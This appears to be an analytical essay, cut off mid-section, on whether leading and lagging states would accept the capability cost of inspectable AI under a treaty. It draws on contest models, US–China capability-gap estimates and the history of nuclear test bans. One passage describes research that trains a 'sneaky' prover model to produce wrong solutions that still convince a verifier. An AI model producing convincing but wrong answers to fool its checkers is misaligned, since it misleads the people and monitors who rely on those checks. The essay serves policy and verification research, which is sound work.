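# Who would accept an AI legibility tax: leader and laggard incentives between rival states

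## What a legibility tax is and how rival states would weigh it

A legibility tax is the performance an AI system gives up because its makers built it so that others can inspect how it works or reasons. The term comes from research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, where it meant a loss of accuracy. A similar trade-off would arise in an arms control agreement under which two rival states built only AI systems that the other side could examine. These might be systems whose inner workings an inspector can interpret, or systems made of separate modules that an inspector can test one at a time. Such designs usually perform worse than opaque ones, so each state would give up some capability. The state with the more capable AI when the talks begin, the leader, may lose more or less capability under the same rule than its rival, the laggard.

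No treaty of this kind exists, so any analysis of one has to rely on formal models of rivalry, measurements of today's legibility tax, and the history of arms control.

### Why a state would want to look inside

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that preventing a war might require credible evidence that a rival is not using civilian AI for military purposes or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It adds that shared safety rules create the same need, because anyone who secretly breaks them gains an advantage over those who follow them.

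In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare states that cannot check on each other to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Such states may be unable to reach deals that both want. The researchers cite the late Cold War as a precedent, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

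Evidence that a state is complying may also reveal its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a largely cryptographic solution. Both sides agree on a piece of code, one side runs it on its own private data, and the other side sees only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations this way today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

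That approach needs no change to the AI itself, but it proves only which computation ran, not what the resulting system will do. A large neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, not written by a programmer. An inspector who wants to know how the system would act in a crisis can test it from outside and hope the tests cover enough, or can ask for a system whose workings people can follow, which means accepting a legibility tax.

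### Where the term comes from

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave the term "legibility tax" its experimental meaning in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its written working became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less reliable at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

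The team then trained the model (the "prover") against a much smaller one (the "verifier"). The prover earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. The verifier learned from both. By the end, the helpful prover solved more problems than the model the team had started from, and people could check its solutions just as easily. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, and this shortfall is the legibility tax.

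The paper cites Leike's 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* for the phrase "legibility tax", but the post uses only the term "alignment taxes", meaning any extra cost of aligning an AI system. Leike also co-wrote the paper.

A legibility tax can arise because a developer limited to checkable designs chooses from a smaller set, and the best design in that set cannot beat the best in the full set. Real training doesn't find the best design in either set, so the constraint can sometimes help. Leike notes that alignment training has raised scores on several benchmarks, which makes the tax negative on those benchmarks. The tax may also be temporary. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason without this constraint and training a second to translate the reasoning into something people can check, which might shrink or remove the tax.

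Applying the term to treaties extends it considerably. Kirchner and colleagues asked whether a reader can tell that an answer is right and deliberately set aside how the model reached it, which a treaty inspector would care about a great deal. Their tax is lost accuracy on one set of school problems, but a treaty would reduce a state's capability in everything it does with AI. The experiment does resemble a treaty in one respect, since a weaker party checks a stronger one. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It went badly when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range or as large as the prover, though the researchers could not rule out poor tuning as the cause.

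### Worse, dearer or later

A legibility tax can take different forms. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, separates performance-competitiveness (how well a system performs relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost-competitiveness (how cheaply its owner can build and run it) and date-competitiveness (how soon it can exist). A legible system might perform worse than an opaque one, perform as well but cost more to run, or match it on both but arrive a year later.

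These can partly be converted into one another. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power a developer must use, each time the system runs, to recover it. If the legible model catches up only when it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. (In his other example, the model makes four attempts on a tenth of its tasks. He puts that tax at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because the first attempt isn't extra.) The conversion matters for states because one with spare chips can recover some of the lost performance, though not an ability that repeated attempts never produce.

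Whether higher cost, lower performance or delay hurts a state most depends on what decides the rivalry. Kokotajlo sketches three futures as illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, an AI project that reaches a certain level improves so fast that it gains a decisive advantage, so almost all that matters is when a system arrives. A system twice as capable and half the price loses if it comes 100 days later. In the second, AI workers fill the world economy over several decades, so cost and performance are decisive and a delay hardly matters. In the third, rival factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and the quality of a leader's AI advisers matters far more than their price. A government that expects the first future could accept a large running cost but refuse a three-month delay, while one that expects the second might accept the delay and refuse the cost.

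### When both sides "pay the same"

How a state judges any such bargain depends on whether it counts absolute gains, meaning what it gains itself, or relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. A treaty that makes both states safer but weaker gives each an absolute gain and an absolute loss, and it may also narrow or widen the gap between them.

Theorists of conflict use a contest function, a formula that turns two rivals' capabilities into each one's chance of winning. The simplest version gives each side a chance equal to its share of their combined capability, so only the ratio between the two capabilities matters. In other versions, the chances depend on the difference between them.

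The numbers below are invented for illustration. The leader has 100 units of capability and the laggard 50. The units could be effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

| Tax | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Difference | Leader's chance (share of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 2.00 | 50 | 67% |
| Proportional: both lose half | 50 | 25 | 2.00 | 25 | 67% |
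| Fixed: both lose 20 units | 80 | 30 | 2.67 | 50 | 73% |
| Progressive: capability to the power 0.9 | 63 | 34 | 1.87 | 29 | 65% |
| Capped: nothing above 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

Each row has a plausible counterpart in engineering. A rule that every system must use half its computing to explain itself might create a proportional tax, and an inspection apparatus that costs the same for every system might create a fixed one. The tax is progressive if larger systems are harder to make understandable. A ban on systems too complex for inspectors to understand would create a cap.

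An equal tax can therefore mean that both sides give up the same share, give up the same number of units, or follow the same rule but give up very different amounts. The fixed tax takes 20 units from each side, a fifth of the leader's total and two-fifths of the laggard's, so the leader's relative advantage grows. The cap takes 60 units from the leader and 10 from the laggard, which eliminates the lead.

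The laggard's choice between the fixed tax and the halving depends on whether it counts absolute or relative gains. The fixed tax leaves it with 30 units and the halving with 25, so a laggard that cares only about its own capability prefers the fixed tax. A laggard that cares about its capability relative to its rival's prefers the halving, because the fixed tax makes its two-to-one disadvantage worse. The halving preserves the leader's ratio but cuts its margin in half, so whether the leader loses standing depends on which contest function is right.

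Two delegations could classify the same tax differently if they measure compute on different scales. Halving effective compute is a proportional tax on a linear scale because it takes the same share from both sides. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, it is a fixed tax because it takes one step from each. Units also affect some of the figures in the progressive row. The ratio of 1.87 holds in any units, but the 63 and the 34 depend on setting the leader's starting point at 100.

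### How far apart the United States and China are

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for leader and laggard today. Measurements of the capability gap between them are mostly in months, but they do not all measure the same thing.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index was American. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

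The most direct comparisons for 2026 come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is itself an agency of one of the two rivals. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 on overall capability, a lag of roughly six months, and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, a lag of roughly four.

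A smaller, more widely quoted figure measures how far open models lag closed ones, rather than how far China lags the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The two lags can differ because American companies also publish open models and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. They are similar for now because strong open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 are Chinese, but they could diverge if even one Chinese company stopped publishing its models.

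The four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule, under which an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Epoch AI warns that its lag estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems.

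The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found Moonshot's newest model well behind the leading American ones on cyber tasks in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. This figure again compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though GLM-5.3 is Chinese.

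Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reports it, disagrees and holds that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. But a percentage lead means little unless the scale is known. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 5% more than Kimi K2.6, which amounts to between six and seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Lags in months are also hard to measure, because new models arrive in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues for comparing smooth trend lines, because matching the laggard to the next frontier model above or below it will either overstate or understate the lag. For publicly released models, a lag of four to eight months seems a fair reading of the 2026 figures.

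Converting a lag in months into a ratio like the two-to-one in the table requires a growth rate. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (again, a round number for illustration), a six-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 3.2. If it grew threefold a year, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.7. Two delegations that agreed on the lag but assumed different growth rates could therefore disagree about how much capability the leader had to lose.

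## The case that an equal tax leaves the leader's position intact

How much capability a leader gives up may matter less if the laggard gives up the same share. On this view, the leader can sign because the treaty leaves its lead over the laggard as large as before, and might even keep that lead from shrinking.

### How a proportional tax cancels out

Write A for the leader's capability and B for the laggard's. A common contest function gives the leader this chance of prevailing:

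Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is. An m of 1 gives the simple share of the total, and a higher m favours the stronger side more. A proportional tax divides both capabilities by the same number k, so the leader's chance becomes:

(A/k)ᵐ / ((A/k)ᵐ + (B/k)ᵐ)

Every term now contains the factor 1/kᵐ, which cancels and leaves the original formula, so the size of the tax does not affect the leader's chance. In the earlier invented example, the leader has 100 units and the laggard has 50. If m is 2, the leader's chance is 10,000 out of 12,500, or 80%. If both sides lose half their capability, it is 2,500 out of 3,125, which is still 80%.

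An equal tax also leaves the gap in months unchanged if both sides follow the same growth path. For example, if effective compute rises tenfold a year, halving it sets each side back about 3.6 months.

States have bargained over ratios before. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cites the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the world wars. It also notes that Japan cheated on its commitments.

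The cancellation fails if security depends on the difference between the two capabilities rather than their ratio. It also fails if any serious rival doesn't accept the tax. If a third state with 40 units stays outside the treaty and m is 1, the leader has 53% of the total before the tax and the outsider has 21%. After the two signatories halve their capability, the leader has 43% and the outsider 35%. The leader is still twice as strong as the laggard, but it has lost ground to the outsider.

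The two states' losses from an equal tax also don't cancel out when they use AI for something other than competing with each other. A government that wants AI to find new medicines bears the full loss from the tax, even if its rival loses just as much.

### The leader's slack

Unlike its rival, a leader may also be able to accept the tax alone and stay ahead. Let R be the ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's. If only the leader accepted the tax, its capability would be divided by k and the ratio would fall to R/k, so it would stay ahead as long as k was smaller than R. A state level with its rival (R = 1) would fall behind if it accepted any tax alone, and a state already behind would fall further behind.

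Under a treaty, the tax applies to both sides, so the leader needs its margin to absorb the tax only if the laggard cheats. Suppose the leader starts 3.2 times as capable and the tax halves capability. If the laggard secretly ignores the rule, the leader is still ahead by 1.6 to one and can survive the betrayal. The laggard would fare much worse if the leader cheated, because it would then be behind by 6.4 to one.

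Whether the United States could stay ahead under a tax that halved its capability alone depends on how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the US lead of roughly four to eight months means it has 2.2 to 4.6 times as much as its rival. It would then stay ahead, though only just at the bottom of the range. If effective compute grows threefold a year, the ratio is between 1.4 and 2.1, and the United States would lose its lead in almost every case.

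The slack argument depends on the leader caring much more about being ahead than about the size of its lead. If a government believes that a three-to-one advantage deters its rival but 1.6 to one doesn't, it has no lead to spare. The lead must also last until the systems that decide the rivalry arrive, which may be years after the agreement is signed.

### Leads that would shrink anyway

A leader deciding whether to sign should compare its future position under the treaty with the position it would hold in a few years without one, not with its position today. If the laggard is catching up, a rule that slows both sides might preserve part of a lead that the leader would otherwise lose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes a tradition of seeking agreements for advantage, in which states sometimes propose limits that look symmetrical but restrict technologies more useful to their adversaries.

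This part of the argument assumes that the lead would shrink and that the rule would reduce how fast the laggard catches up. American officials argued about both assumptions in 1958, when President Eisenhower had to decide whether to stop testing nuclear weapons.

### What the scientists told Eisenhower

In January 1958 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, commissioned a study of a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the panel, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Its findings of 27 March are in the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's series of historical documents.

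The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of the year, but it expected the lead to disappear if testing went on indefinitely. A warhead of a given weight can produce only so much explosive power, and American designs for heavy warheads were already close to that limit. The Soviet Union would probably improve faster after 1958 because it was starting from behind, and the two countries would eventually reach comparable capability.

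Despite this, Bethe's panel could not agree on whether a ban would give the United States a net military advantage. Its members thought that leaks and espionage would narrow the gap even without tests, and that the Soviet Union would probably soon have warheads good enough for most of its major military needs.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, and the President's Science Advisory Committee went further when they discussed the panel's report from 8 to 10 April. According to a declassified account in an online archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD, the committee concluded that a ban would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained". It wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, the American test series planned for that year.

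Killian's office made the point most clearly in a paper that Keeny sent to Eisenhower's staff in August as background for a meeting with the president (*Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*). The paper argued that more tests would make American weapons stronger in absolute terms but would not improve the country's relative strength and might reduce it. It added that an earlier ban would have left the United States with a much greater relative advantage.

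The same advisers opposed a freeze where the United States was behind. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) encloses the record of a 26 April meeting at which Dulles summarised Killian's studies of a ban on testing ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union seemed significantly ahead, and if testing stopped soon, the Soviets might have a working missile force while the United States had none. Killian's committee hoped that a quick deal on nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to demand a missile ban too.

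Both governments also tried to choose a convenient moment to stop. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt from 31 March. Eisenhower replied that the Soviets had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity", according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. By July, Greene (1958) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, Eisenhower was himself inclined to have the Atomic Energy Commission add any tests it really needed to Hardtack before he made a decision. If a freeze protects whatever lead exists when it starts, each side has a reason to speed up its work beforehand.

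### What the opponents replied

Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, accepted the estimates of who was ahead. In a memorandum that Lay circulated to the NSC (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958), he argued that the gap would narrow with or without tests, though more slowly without them. He thereby conceded much of what Killian needed, since the leader is better off if its lead shrinks slowly.

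Quarles's better argument was that a lead in warheads did not amount to a lead in military strength. If Soviet designers could not match the power of an American missile warhead, they could build missiles that carried heavier warheads, make the missiles more accurate or build more of them. The two countries' needs also differed. Bethe's panel had noted that American missiles had to fly further and so needed lighter warheads, and that small nuclear weapons were perhaps worth more to the United States, which had to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. Quarles agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that a ban would be a "distinct disadvantage" in the long run, and he would accept one only as part of a wider agreement.

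Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concentrated on cheating. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, summarises a September 1958 meeting at which he listed the loopholes in a test ban. A state might test in space, or muffle the shock of an underground explosion so that distant instruments missed it. Livermore wanted to develop small weapons, and Teller said the United States did not know what the Soviet Union had done with weapons of that size.

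In March 1960, Eisenhower promised to do nothing that would put the United States at a relative disadvantage, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that the Soviet Union would test nuclear weapons while the United States could not. Eisenhower agreed that this was the only real hazard, but he thought a short moratorium was safe because Moscow would run a great risk of being caught if it cheated.

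Eisenhower had reasons besides Killian's argument for offering a one-year moratorium on testing in August 1958. Burr and Montford report that he told Lewis Strauss, the former chairman of the commission, that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, worried about losing the support of Japan, West Germany and Britain. The documents show that the relative-advantage argument reached the president and that he cared about relative position, but not that the argument decided the matter.

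### The treaty that passed and the treaty that failed

The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Negotiators had failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

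This treaty resembles a tax more closely than a ban does. The signatories could keep improving their weapons, but underground tests cost more, and Strauss had told Dulles in 1958 that they also yielded less information. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* (1959), Killian had suggested an atmospheric ban of this kind as a fallback. He advised the president to find out first how much it would add to the cost of the American programme and how useful the data from the remaining tests would be.

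Opponents still thought the treaty would hurt the United States. Time's *Of Treaties & Togas* reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, told the Senate he doubted the United States could keep its superiority under the treaty. Teller testified that the treaty would stop the country from perfecting a defence against ballistic missiles, which might decide whether it survived. The argument that equal losses cancel out does not answer his objection, because a state that needs a working missile defence gains nothing from knowing that its rival cannot build one either.

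The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in all environments could maintain American superiority. They later accepted the treaty, on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

France and China stayed out of the treaty, which both regarded as superpower hypocrisy, according to Burr and Montford. China was determined to build a bomb, and it had some reason to feel singled out, since Kennedy's officials hoped that a test ban would restrain or at least isolate it. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France held 50 in the South Pacific. Laggards outside the agreement thus kept catching up through atmospheric testing, which the leaders had given up.

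India raised a similar complaint against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which banned all nuclear explosions. It refused to sign because the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm and left them free to improve their weapons through computer simulation and laboratory experiments. India tested in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. A freeze would attract a leader because it keeps everyone in the same order, which is close to what India found unacceptable.

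Killian's reasoning should have favoured American ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. By the late 1990s the United States had carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, and its main rival had collapsed. But the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval. Opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance, and that the United States might need tests to be sure its ageing warheads still worked.

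So a leading state can reject a shared limit even when its own advisers see it as an advantage. The Senate approved the limit that made testing more expensive and rejected the one that ended it. Two votes 36 years apart cannot prove that this difference explains the outcomes, but anyone designing a legibility treaty should expect a smaller tax to be easier to ratify.

### From warheads to AI systems

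A test ban restricts future designs but leaves every warhead already in the stockpile as powerful as before. A legibility tax would also weaken systems in use, because a state would have to replace its opaque systems with less capable ones. Killian never had to ask Eisenhower to weaken the existing arsenal. The closest parallel is the fear in 1999 that warheads would decay without tests, but that decay would be slow and uncertain, while the loss of capability from a legibility tax would be immediate and intended.

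A tax also does not necessarily slow either side down, because dividing both sides' capability by k leaves their growth rates unchanged. If a lead of 3.2 to one would shrink to two to one in a year without a treaty, it would shrink just as fast with both sides' capability halved. A proportional tax therefore does not protect a lead that is eroding.

The rule would preserve the lead only if it slowed the laggard's progress relative to the leader's. This might happen if weaker AI systems contributed less to AI research and the laggard relied more on AI for that research. If the leader relied on it more, the rule would make the lead shrink faster.

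The American lead in AI also may not be eroding. Bethe's panel expected the Soviet Union to catch up partly because physics limits the power of a warhead of a given weight, which leaves a leader near the limit little room to improve. Nobody has found a comparable limit for AI. Epoch AI's measurements don't show whether the lead is shrinking, because the gap between Chinese and American models varied widely from 2023 to 2025. A leader that expects to keep its lead without a treaty has no reason to accept one to preserve that lead.

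### Where the lead comes from

How much of a six-month lead a state can safely give up depends on how it got ahead, which the slack argument leaves out. A leader with more chips than its rival can use some of them to recover the performance it gives up, and it keeps the chips after the inspectors leave. A leader whose advantage is a secret method is in a worse position, because an inspector who can follow how its system works may learn why it works so well, and the laggard could then copy the method.

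Another leader might be ahead because it skipped the work of making its systems understandable. The same rule would then demand more of it than of a rival that had already done that work. The tax would not be proportional, so here too its effects on the two would not cancel out.

Bethe relied on this kind of distinction in November 1958, when Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked him how a long moratorium would affect the American position. As Burr and Montford summarise his answer, the United States was "in a far better position to continue nuclear weapons development" because it understood how its weapons worked better than the Soviet Union did. A test ban would not take that understanding away. But his panel had also warned that the weapons laboratories would deteriorate rapidly if their scientists came to believe a ban was permanent, so even a lead in understanding depended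 on keeping the scientists who had it.

The objection narrows the case for signing but does not defeat it. A leader that is ahead because of its chips, or because it understands its systems better than its rival does, could accept a proportional tax and expect to stay ahead, but one that depends on secrecy could not count on that, however many months ahead it was when it signed.

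## The case that the leader loses more and will refuse

Protecting secret methods is only one reason a leader might refuse a legibility treaty. A leader with more chips than its rival may expect to win the race if nobody signs. The treaty may also weaken the leader's best systems more than the laggard's, and a heavy legibility tax could let a rival overtake it by cheating. American officials faced a similar choice around 1970, when the United States led the Soviet Union in a new kind of missile, and they decided not to give it up.

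### A race the leader expects to win

The argument for signing was strongest for a leader whose lead would shrink anyway, and it is weaker for one that expects to pull further ahead. Suppose a leader is 3.2 times as capable as its rival today and expects to be ten times as capable in two years. A treaty that held the ratio at 3.2 would make it give up a large gain without protecting it from any loss. A legibility tax could hold the ratio there if the leader was pulling ahead by using AI to do AI research.

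*Arms Races and Arms Control* (Kydd 2000) formally models how hawks see such a choice, and *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt 2018) describes the model stage by stage. Two states, North and South, want opposite divisions of something they can share, such as a disputed territory. North proposes a division, and South accepts or rejects it. First North and then South decides how much of its national income to spend on weapons. Weapons improve a state's chance of winning a war but leave it less to consume. North then makes another proposal, after which each state can attack.

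War is costly, so there is always some division of what two states dispute that both prefer to fighting. Which divisions they both prefer depends on how well each side has armed. If South spends too little on arms, North can credibly threaten war and South must concede something. If South spends enough to deter North, the existing division stands. If South spends still more, it can make demands of its own. North has the same three choices, and a richer state can more easily afford enough arms to make demands.

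When each state knows the other's income, both can work out how a race would end. They settle at the start on a division that reflects their relative strength, so the stronger state gets its concession without a race. Both then spend only enough to maintain that division.

An arms race can begin when South doubts that North is rich and rejects its demand. A rich North then arms heavily and gets a better division in later bargaining, while a poor North arms only enough to keep what it has. South learns how strong North is from the build-up, and neither side goes to war. If South is more willing to believe that North is rich, it concedes at once, so a poor North can sometimes bluff successfully. Kydd concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve in disputes where uncertainty could lead to war, which is when states need it most.

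In the model, the expected winner will refuse an agreement that gives it less than it expects from the race after subtracting the cost of racing, but it may accept a better one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) makes a similar point about officials who believed in nuclear superiority. They should still want superiority at the lowest possible cost, so their belief alone cannot explain why deals fail.

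A legibility tax on its own could still be a bad offer for a leader that expects to pull ahead. The laggard would have to compensate the leader for the gains it gave up, perhaps with concessions on trade or territory. It would do so only if it believed the leader's forecast, and a laggard that expected to catch up would see no reason to offer compensation.

The leader may also suspect the laggard's motives for proposing a limit. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union used arms control to hold back American technology where the Soviets were behind. Trachtenberg also believes that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and will not accept meaningful limits on the military build-ups that serve this aim. But a treaty can still be possible when a state wants an advantage from it. Killian and his colleagues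 wanted a nuclear test ban partly because they thought it would preserve an American advantage.

### Rules that take more from the stronger side

The progressive tax in the earlier table raises each side's capability to the power of 0.9, which reduces a leader's advantage from 3.2 times its rival's capability to 2.8 times. An exponent of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.8 times. With the contest function used earlier and m = 2, the leader's chance of prevailing falls from 91% to 89% under the mild tax and to 76% under the steep one. In these illustrative cases, a progressive tax must be fairly steep before it does much damage to the leader's position.

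The tax slows the growth of both states, so the ratio between them shrinks. A delegation that measured the gap in months could miss this loss to the leader. If both states follow the same growth path, a laggard that was six months behind before the tax will still be six months behind after it.

A cap on AI capability is harsher on the leader than a legibility tax. If the treaty sets the cap at the level of today's best system, the leader gives up nothing when it signs, but it can't improve its systems any further. A laggard six months behind can reach the cap six months later. If the treaty sets the cap lower, the leader must also replace systems it already uses. A leader with more chips could keep some advantage by running more copies of the permitted system, unless the treaty also limited the number of copies.

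### What an inspector learns

Inspection could harm the leader more than the tax does. States often fear that a rival will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman point out that the rival could remove this fear by giving inspectors enough access. They argue that arms control is rare because the same access can make the inspected state less secure.

In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either takes costly action, such as going to war or building arms, or offers to settle their disputes. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state still learns of the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. Without a deal, the other state will invest, because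 new weapons would force the monitoring state to offer it more.

A deal can deter secret arming if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where G is what the state gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if its new weapons appear, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it.

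The inequality, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, sets a minimum for τ, and their security requirement sets a maximum. Inspectors may learn things unrelated to compliance, and if they learn too much, their government will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. A deal needs a level of inspection that satisfies both requirements. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find such a level, however strong the temptation to cheat.

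A legibility treaty might make cheating harder to deter and the leader's technology harder to protect. The larger the tax, the more a state gains by secretly building an untaxed system, so deterring either the leader or the laggard requires closer inspection. Closer inspection of the leader's systems gives the laggard more to copy.

Coe and Vaynman write mainly about military weaknesses that inspectors might expose. Applying their model to copying is a natural extension, because the model covers any information that helps the monitoring side in an arms race. They expect the trade-off to be worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the weapons it has agreed to limit. Inspectors at a missile factory can sometimes check for banned missiles without learning how the permitted ones work, but inspectors of a legible AI system are there to learn how it works, which may be the secret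 the state wants to protect.

The historical evidence for this case starts with Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

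Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspections would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and the United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

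Negotiators can reduce the problem, as they did for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. It later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because they could expose its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. American negotiators then proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the facility but would not reveal the details of permitted ones.

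These cases are better evidence that inspection is dangerous than that it hurts the leader more than the laggard. Iraq and Britain feared that inspectors would find their weaknesses, and a laggard may have more to hide. The American concern about stealth technology is the closest parallel to a leader's fear of being copied, and the negotiators found a way to address it. According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but does not mean the trade-off caused all that spending.

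How much a leader in AI would lose through inspection depends on how well it can keep its methods secret without a treaty. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that such knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 helped competitors simply by proving that the approach worked.

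They also cite Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, trained models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. The companies allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If an inspector reveals a method that the laggard would have discovered within four months anyway, the leader loses at most four months of its lead, though that could still be most of an American lead of four to eight months. The leader has more to lose if inspectors reveal knowledge that would otherwise stay secret for years. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines as technologies where leads have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how, which an inspector would learn little about from reading an AI system.

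### How the laggard could overtake by cheating

A large tax gives the laggard a chance to overtake the leader by cheating, which it would not have without a treaty. If the leader is 2.2 times as capable as the laggard and the tax cuts capability to a third, a laggard that secretly ignores the rule will be about 1.4 times as capable as a leader that obeys it. The laggard can also suffer badly if the leader cheats, but only the leader risks losing first place.

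The leader could keep an opaque, untaxed system in reserve and switch it on if it caught the laggard cheating. But the laggard's inspectors might not be able to tell that reserve from a violation. Without a reserve, the leader would need time to build or retrain an opaque system, and the laggard could use its advantage in the meantime. The leader's willingness to sign therefore depends on whether it expects to detect cheating early enough to respond.

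### The American lead in multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and direct each at a different target. The United States began testing them in 1968 (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). It had capped its intercontinental missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads on them. They could also overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

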